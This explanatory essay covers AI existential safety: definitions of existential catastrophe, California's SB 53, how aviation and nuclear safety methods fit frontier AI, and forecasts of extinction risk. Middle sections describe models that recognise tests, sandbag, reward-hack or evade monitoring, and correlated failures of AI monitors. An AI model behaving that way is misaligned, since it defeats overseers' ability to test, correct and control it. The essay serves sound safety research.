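# Existential safety: how to reason about preventing catastrophe from advanced AI

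## What existential safety means

Existential safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been, and existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe. Philosophers developed these two concepts in the early 2000s to think about nuclear war, engineered viruses and asteroids as well as AI, and computer scientists took them up later. Most of the practical questions now concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

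### Extinction and lost potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the original definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted dangers by scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and by intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning they could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

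Existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as its annihilation. Bostrom counts a life sentence in prison as terminal, even though the prisoner goes on living. A species could likewise survive but lose nearly everything it might have had. A repressive world government that nobody could ever remove would be terminal, whereas a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but endurable in this technical sense, because humanity could eventually recover.

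Bostrom revised the wording in 2013 to refer to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development" (quoted in Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk*, 2024). The word "desirable" has been contentious ever since. The philosopher Toby Ord left it out of *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, or what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. A new dark age that eventually ended would not count. Although the definition refers to humanity, Ord says it leaves room for the value of other animals and of our successors, as quoted in the Convergence Analysis post *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

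### Why "AI safety" was not enough

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, explained why existential safety needs its own name in the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Talking about AI safety became respectable around 2015 and 2016, and researchers who worried about extinction began to use the phrase as a euphemism for that worry. Critch often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars was not really AI safety, even though self-driving cars can run people over.

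Ordinary safety deals with acute harm at a particular place and time. A threat to humanity might instead develop over years, across many companies and countries, with nobody in particular at fault. Critch saw existential safety as partly like crash prevention and partly like ethics, in the sense of principles that let many parties work together without harming one another.

The two kinds of safety still overlap. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argued that a safety solution for today's vehicles could help with far stronger systems if it generalises. But a technique that works now and fails later could do harm by creating a false sense of security. They also judged that the AI systems deployed in 2020 were too limited to pose an existential risk, a judgment that should not be applied to the models of 2026.

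Critch and Krueger use "existential" more narrowly than Bostrom, for literal extinction only, because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters. Critch prefers to call a permanent dictatorship a "societal scale risk", so that people who want to prevent one don't first have to settle whether it would be worse than extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) keeps the wider meaning and includes any AI risk at least as morally significant as extinction. The wider meaning is still more common. It is less precise, but a definition limited to extinction would leave out some of the outcomes people most fear from AI.

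### Catastrophic risk and two test cases

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it. The threshold for such harm is a matter of convention. Definitions of global catastrophe tend to require a significant loss of human life, and Cremer and Kemp give a tenth of the world's population as an example. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a far lower threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy from AGORA, a collection of AI laws).

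The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The act excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

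A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, sixteen million times the California figure. Bostrom and Ord would still not call it an existential catastrophe if the survivors, more than seven billion of them, went on to rebuild. But Cremer and Kemp argue that nobody understands societies well enough to reliably separate recoverable disasters from unrecoverable ones, and a plague on that scale could lead to wars and failed states. It seems fair to call the pandemic certainly a catastrophe, with some risk of becoming an existential one. Under SB 53 it would count only if a frontier model had materially contributed, for instance by helping someone make the pathogen.

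A stable world dictatorship that kills no one could still be an existential catastrophe in the wide sense, if it is permanent and bleak enough to rule out most of what the future could have held. Yet if it causes no deaths, injuries or property losses, SB 53 does not cover it, even though the law was written for much smaller disasters.

Permanence is hard to observe, though. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a regime that advanced AI has made impossible to overthrow. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to be freed. Intuitively, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if the public learns only later that the regime is permanent. People living through such an event would have to judge from probabilities whether it was existential.

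### Routes to disaster, and the decisions they bear on

AI could contribute to harm on this scale through deliberate misuse. The findings in SB 53 mention hacking and biological attacks, and Bostrom worried that a small group might control the first superintelligence and impose its values on the world. Another risk is loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In Bostrom's early example, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. People could also lose influence gradually as companies and states hand more and more work to AI systems to avoid falling behind competitors. This could happen without malice or a system escaping control, even if each system serves its owner well. Critch thinks extinction is most likely to come this way, through side effects that build up like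 pollution until an economy of machines keeps running in conditions that people cannot survive.

A developer faces these dangers when deciding whether to train a more capable model, whether to use it inside the company, whether to release it, and whether to slow down or stop, as leading companies briefly did in 2026. Keeping a model in-house puts it out of reach of most would-be attackers, but loss of control could begin before any release. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, with thresholds they set themselves, that describes how they review their risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

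### Odds, stakes and expected value

Such choices depend on the probability and severity of each outcome. Probability here means the degree of belief that the available evidence justifies. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people deciding whether to run it could act only on what they knew at the time.

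Expected value combines the two quantities. It is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose a company scores a successful release at +10, a disaster at −500 and holding the model back at +4. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, release has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9, slightly better than holding back. At 2 per cent, it falls to −0.2, and holding back is better. The two options have equal expected value when the chance of disaster is about 1.2 per cent.

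That sort of precision is realistic for a roulette wheel, whose construction fixes the odds, or for a motor insurer, which has millions of past journeys to count. Uncertainty is deep when no single set of probabilities is well supported. One competent forecaster might put the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent and another at 10 per cent, with neither able to show the other to be wrong. In the example, release is then worth about 9.5 on the first forecast and −41 on the second. The formula still gives a value for each forecast, but it no longer settles whether to release, and averaging the two forecasts would only hide the disagreement.

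Expected value can also sharpen the definition of existential catastrophe itself. In one of the versions that Greaves considers, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of how the world turns out, and E_C[V] and E_X[V] are the same quantity if C happened and if humanity went immediately and painlessly extinct, respectively. The fraction α sets how much must be lost. Greaves suggests 90 per cent but would accept 50.

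Whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on α, the share of the future's expected value that must be lost. If the future is worth 100 and extinction 0, a pandemic that lowers the expected value to 95 causes a loss of 5 per cent, far below α whether it is set at 50 or 90 per cent. A dictatorship with a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever, worth 2 if it lasts and 100 if it falls, has an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. That loss of about 88 per cent is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but falls just short if α is 90 per cent. Greaves considers this vagueness appropriate because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

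### Whose idea of a good future?

Cremer and Kemp object to how the field has filled in V. They argue that the standard definition grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three contested commitments: that developing posthuman forms of life is valuable (transhumanism), that we should seek the greatest possible sum of well-being, however many beings that takes (total utilitarianism), and that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future (strong longtermism).

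Cremer and Kemp's best evidence is Bostrom's 2013 list of existential risks, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that list, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress would have suffered an existential catastrophe, in the same broad class as extinction by nuclear war. Few people would class those outcomes together. In a survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs. They grant that unpopularity does not make a view wrong, but they worry that a small group could build its own ethics into assessments of risk that affect everyone.

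Ord uses more neutral wording and would have humanity reduce existential risk before holding a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to that potential without some prior idea of what it contains. They also object that the usual definitions never specify how large the loss must be. Greaves's α partly answers this second objection, but it doesn't settle which values to use.

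One reply is that extinction is bad on almost any view, and Cremer and Kemp largely agree. They accept that extinction may be an outcome "most people would agree we should avoid", and think the serious disagreement lies beyond that point. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, a philosopher they cite, argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, without appealing to people who would never be born. Greaves notes that extinction may not be enormously bad according to some theories that assess outcomes by their effects on particular people, or some that give strong priority to reducing suffering. Some writers also think animals would be better off without us. But these doubts are strongest when the extinction in question is painless and distant. An AI disaster in the near future would kill about eight billion people who are already alive, and the ordinary prohibition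 on killing is enough to condemn that, whatever one thinks of arguments based on the size of the future.

This reply covers only extinction, so other forms of existential catastrophe need separate arguments. Cremer and Kemp suggest starting with dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and a permanent AI-backed tyranny is a good candidate. Greaves expects that even people unmoved by extinction would probably count it as an existential catastrophe. Whether technological stagnation counts is much harder to agree on, and the answer bears directly on whether to stop building AI. Anyone who considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe must count the chance that a halt becomes permanent as an existential risk. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to stop, if one of them thinks people could live well under permanent stagnation.

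## How it differs from ordinary safety engineering

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades managing the risk of very unlikely but severe disasters. Their methods depend on assumptions about the machine, the tests and the people in charge, and several of these are doubtful for advanced AI. The methods also assume that somebody will be left to correct a mistake, which is false for an existential catastrophe.

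### Making an airliner or a reactor safe

Airliners sold in the United States need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The manufacturer first defines the aircraft and the conditions it will fly in, including turbulence and lightning. Engineers then work out what would happen if each of its functions failed and sort the failures by severity. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, is allowed about once in a thousand flight hours. A catastrophic failure kills two or more people and usually destroys the aircraft. Its probability must be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause it.

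The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the one-in-a-billion limit from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so each condition is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or less than one per billion flight hours.

Engineers use a fault tree to check a design against the limit. They put the disaster at the top and work down to the combinations of smaller faults that would cause it. They take the rate of each smaller fault from the service history of similar parts, where one exists. If two faults are independent, the chance of both is the product of their probabilities.

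One pair of faults in the FAA's worked example combines a fault that appears in flight once in 100,000 hours with a hidden fault that arises once in a million hours. Over a 2.5-hour flight, the first has a probability of 2.5 in 100,000. The hidden fault can last ten hours before a check finds it, so its probability is 1 in 100,000. The probability of both is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The tree has seven such combinations of faults, with a total probability of about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour. That is within the limit, but the design still fails because one combination includes a hidden fault that can go 1,000 hours without a check and reaches a probability of 4 in 1,000, four times what the FAA allows. An aircraft with that fault is one more fault away from disaster, which the low total doesn't show. The FAA also warns that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show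 that a catastrophe is sufficiently improbable, because the inputs and methods are too uncertain.

Nuclear engineers use fault trees as part of probabilistic risk assessment. A history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a study called WASH-1400 as the turning point in the industry's use of this method. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, analysts first choose the outcome to prevent, usually damage to the reactor core. They list events that could lead to it, such as a burst cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They then use an event tree to trace how the plant responds, such as whether the pump starts, the valve opens or the operators make a mistake. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the backup cooling fails in one case out of 10,000. That sequence adds one in 10 million per year to the risk of core damage.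 Analysts add up all the sequences and report a range of values to show the uncertainty.

If the risk is too high, engineers reduce it in the order that safety standards recommend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes that order: engineers design the danger out if possible, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on instructions last, because people may not follow them. Once the machine is in service, engineers update their failure rates from its record, and investigators trace accidents and near misses back to causes that were missing from the trees.

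### No fixed specification

A fault tree can only cover a system whose limits someone has defined. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability must be explicit about what it covers, since no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An aircraft's flight manual lists many of the conditions under which the aircraft is safe to fly, but frontier models have nothing comparable. People use the same model to write software, discuss their health and operate other programs, and they find new uses after release.

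What a model can do also depends on the prompt and the tools attached to it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. The system tested is then different from the one the public uses. Small changes in a test's wording can also change the result.

The assumption holds better for narrow products. A company that uses a model only to sort insurance claims can write down its inputs and permitted actions, but the model's developer cannot do this for every customer. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, and instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. AI developers could do the same, but they would first need to know which design features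 make a model safe.

### What a clean record proves

Testing seems to offer a way round an incomplete specification: run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose that every trial has the same chance of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

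(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still plausibly be 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per flight hour takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

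Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and assumed, generously, that each program's early rate of improvement would continue. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

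Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a spotless test. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Past success with the same development method can justify more confidence, but after ten successes in ten projects, a similar calculation still leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. That calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. Successive frontier models differ in capability, and the danger grows with capability.

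Mathematical proof avoids the problem of counting trials, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Engineers can describe a correct sorting program exactly, but nobody has an equally exact description of an AI system that will never contribute to a catastrophe.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run many copies of a model at once, often faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that such testing can work for systems that act rarely. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 16 months. Suppose a developer runs a million test conversations without a serious failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then three in a million, which is still compatible with 3,000 serious failures in a billion public conversations.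 That bound is useful if the failure is a rude answer, but it offers no reassurance if a single failure could be irreversible.

Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic about measurement. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. This is compatible with the older papers, which concern extreme reliability, because counting failures works well at modest levels.

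The record outside the laboratory is no substitute. Databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they over-represent events that attracted attention, and Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control. A good record can also end abruptly. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

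### Failures that happen together

Since testing cannot establish one-in-a-billion reliability, engineers aim for it by combining less reliable parts. For example, three teams might each write a version of the same program, with the system using the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would fail about once in 93 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1 per cent.

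John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than independence would predict, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

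At high reliability, further testing cannot establish that software versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose the real rate is once in 10 million. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, so the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent and believe the system was far safer than it was.

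AI systems make the problem worse because many of them share a design. A million copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and an input that misleads one may mislead them all. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) lists correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the factors that could make harm catastrophic. Safeguards can fail together too. Suppose that three AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their errors are independent, only one in a million gets past all three. If they come from the same base model and miss the same actions, one in 100 still gets through. Developers can reduce the overlap by combining different models with human reviewers and limits built into the hardware, but they still have to find out how much overlap remains.

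### A system that reacts to being tested

An advanced AI model might behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, whereas an aircraft wing bends the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some ordinary products also behave differently under test. The most famous are the Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then, but people had written that deception into the software.

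The 2025 edition of the guidance by Barrett and colleagues says more about two related dangers. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which could include whether it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for instance in a test of dangerous abilities. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that more capable models may make assessments less accurate, particularly when they act as agents, pursuing tasks over many steps with some independence. OpenAI's safety framework already covers sandbagging.

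The effect on the arithmetic can be large. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction d of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests reveal how it would otherwise act, so the upper bound rises from 3/n to

3 / ((1 − d) × n)

A million clean tests normally give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. If the model recognises 90 per cent of them as tests, the bound rises to 3 in 100,000. At 99.9 per cent it is 3 in 1,000, and if the model recognises every test, the clean record gives no bound. The testers don't know what share the model recognises. They could ask it which scenarios look artificial, but a model that hides its behaviour might also hide what it has noticed.

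This can happen even if the model isn't scheming. Training rewards whatever scores well, and models can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. A model trained repeatedly on one kind of safety test could learn to pass that test without becoming safer in other situations. More realistic tests would help with both problems, though Ziosi and colleagues note that they are often slow and expensive, and some pose security risks.

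### Survivors who can correct the mistake

After an air crash, investigators recover the wreckage, find the cause and recommend changes that make later flights safer. Every step depends on the world continuing much as before. After human extinction, no one would be left to investigate. In an unrecoverable dystopia, many survivors might understand exactly what went wrong but have no power to change it.

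Experience can still be useful. If dangerous behaviour appears first in weaker models or in contained settings, developers can study it there, much as nuclear regulators study events that could have led to an accident. But it is hard to know whether these failures resemble the ones that could cause a catastrophe. A failed attempt by an AI system to avoid monitoring leaves evidence that developers can study, but a more capable system might succeed and leave none.

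The industry also fails to learn from some of its experience. Mandatory reporting of serious AI incidents is concentrated in the European Union, according to Ziosi and colleagues, and only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible corrective action. By the standards of ordinary safety engineering, that is a serious defect, regardless of any extinction risk.

### Where AI companies depart from established practice

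Ziosi and colleagues reviewed each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and listed 39 open problems. In nearly half of them, frontier AI clashes with established methods or strains them. About a dozen are failures to apply what experts already broadly agree on. They propose no solutions, but their review shows how far current practice is from the aviation model.

The largest difference is that safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger set responses. If a model can help design a pathogen, the danger also depends on who has access to it, what else an attacker would need, and how well the safeguards work. A threshold based on ability alone leaves these out, so it is hard to say how strong the protection should be.

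Companies also tend to assess how much risk a model adds compared with some baseline. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. AI developers choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each release is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each increase looks small. When companies use one another's models as baselines, risk can rise this way across the whole industry.

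Engineers normally add a safety margin for what they have failed to foresee. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for weak tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that people find ways around. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave it out. This is strange, because the case for a margin is strongest when the estimates are poor. Evidence about the safeguards is also thin, since many are new and some have no sustained record in real use.

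Two further gaps matter especially for existential safety. Companies tend to judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they decide whether the total risk is acceptable. Outsiders also know little about how companies decide to use new models internally, where the most advanced systems often run first. Outside assessors could help, but the developer frequently chooses and pays them, and tests that examine only a model's outputs can miss dangers that deeper access would reveal.

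### What AI can still borrow

Some researchers see these gaps as a reason to copy other industries more closely. Ziosi and colleagues describe several attempts. Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend older techniques such as the fishbone diagram, in which analysts start from a harmful outcome and work back to its possible causes, though they caution that it works poorly for competitive races. Campos and colleagues (2025) adapt a complete risk management framework from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) trace paths forwards from a model's capabilities and backwards from harms, much as engineers combine event trees with fault trees.

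Such models can produce numerical estimates of risk. In the approach that Ziosi and colleagues attribute to Murray and colleagues (2025), analysts choose a scenario, such as a criminal group using AI in a ransomware attack on small businesses. They divide the attack into steps, estimate how often each would succeed without AI, and estimate how much AI changes the odds. Researchers have built nine such models for cyberattacks. Cybercrime suits the method because it has a long record of victims, losses and failed attempts, but for loss of control, most of the inputs would be expert guesses.

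Specialists from both fields debated the comparison at a meeting during the AI Action Summit, an international conference. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that some participants thought limits like aviation's were hard to set for a technology that is general-purpose, constantly changing and short of data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss thresholds. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI thresholds must wait for a long accident record. But early reactor engineers could study pumps, pipes and valves separately, while AI developers have no comparable parts with known failure rates.

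Leveson's later work avoids failure rates. Her systems approach treats safety as a problem of control, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts list the actions that keep a system safe and ask how each could go wrong: nobody takes it, someone takes it when they shouldn't, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. For example, an order to halt an AI training run might never come because staff rely on reports written by the model under suspicion, or it might come too late because the only executive who can approve it is absent. Analysts can find both problems without estimating probabilities, and both suggest an obvious repair. But the method cannot show whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept, and it still depends on analysts thinking of the right interactions.

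Advocates of borrowing from ordinary safety engineering seem right about most of the process. Without knowing a failure rate, developers can list hazards, look for shared causes of failure, refuse to depend on a single safeguard and leave a safety margin for what they don't know. But they can't estimate risk numerically with the confidence of aviation engineers, who have well-understood parts and a long service record to rely on.

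Computer security may be a closer model, since security engineers already assume an adversary. An attacker looks for the one input that works, so a low failure rate on typical inputs offers little protection. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Security engineers identify what they need to protect, where trusted parts of the system meet untrusted ones, and how an attacker might cross that boundary.

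Security teams usually defend against people outside the system. To guard against loss of control, developers would also have to treat the model as untrusted by limiting its permissions, keeping its activity logs where it cannot alter them, and requiring human approval for dangerous actions. They can take these measures without estimating how likely the model is to misbehave. But security teams expect some attacks to succeed and rely on fixing the flaw afterwards, which works only while people can still change the system.

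## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Aircraft engineers can base a failure rate on records of millions of past flights. Nobody has such a record for extinction from AI, yet people often estimate its probability, and their estimates range from almost zero to 99 per cent. Some estimates come from surveys and others from arguments that split the disaster into steps. A few researchers have begun to build formal models. All of these methods rely heavily on judgment.

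### What "a 10 per cent chance" could mean

When a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, listeners can check whether it rains on about one in ten such days. Humanity will develop advanced AI only once, so a 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI has to be a degree of belief, meaning that the speaker is as confident of extinction as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Others can still test the speaker's calibration on other questions by checking whether about a tenth of the things they call 10 per cent likely happen. Good calibration there supports the extinction forecast only if the speaker's skill on those questions carries over to forecasting extinction.

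Waiting for the outcome hardly helps us choose between forecasts of extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of extinction this century at 0.1 per cent and another puts it at 10 per cent. If humanity survives, someone who trusted them equally at the start should favour the first by only 53 to 47, because they gave survival probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. A record without disasters is also weak evidence that the risk is low. By the 3/n rule, a hundred years without one would still be compatible with a risk of 3 per cent a year.

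The number also needs a deadline, a definition of the disaster and an assumption about how people will respond. Two people who agree about everything else might give estimates of 10 per cent and 2 per cent because the first assumes that nobody slows AI development and the second expects governments to step in.

### Asking AI researchers

In the autumn of 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers, 15 per cent of those contacted. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The survey included three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw at most one.

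| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very large numbers. The medians are also inconsistent with one another. Extinction through losing control of AI is only one kind of extinction that AI advances could cause, so it cannot be more likely than all kinds combined, but its median was twice as high. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine. Adding a deadline should have lowered the estimate, if anything, and the median stayed the same.

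Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach the same chance for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when the question included example odds of rare events. The effect on AI researchers is probably smaller, because they are more used to numbers, but it could still be substantial.

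The survey is therefore poor evidence that the risk is 5 per cent, but much better evidence of opinion in the field. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so concern about extinction was common among people who publish AI research. The low response rate could have skewed that share in either direction.

### Asking trained forecasters

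AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried combining subject knowledge with forecasting skill. From June to October 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading others.

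According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* lists median estimates for extinction from AI of 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, an eightfold gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers had hoped the groups would converge, but few people changed their minds.

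Selection may explain part of the gap. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. One reader of the results also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world.

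The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 per cent.

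Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of existential risk, so the results don't show that the experts are closer to the truth about extinction. The forecasters most and least worried about AI had made similar predictions on many short-run indicators. They disagree mainly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, which no question has yet tested.

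Newer estimates still differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent as of March 2026, with AI contributing about three percentage points. In 2020, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a public event at Harvard chose the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The question came from the 2023 survey, with an added phrase about AI development continuing "unimpeded". People who choose to attend such an event are not typical, so the result is weak evidence of wider opinion.

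Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated why AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. Field found that many experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that opinion split between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an agent that may escape control.

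### Multiplying the steps to disaster

An estimate is easier to criticise if its author shows the steps, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He gave a probability for each of six claims about the period up to 2070, each time assuming the earlier claims were true.

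| Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
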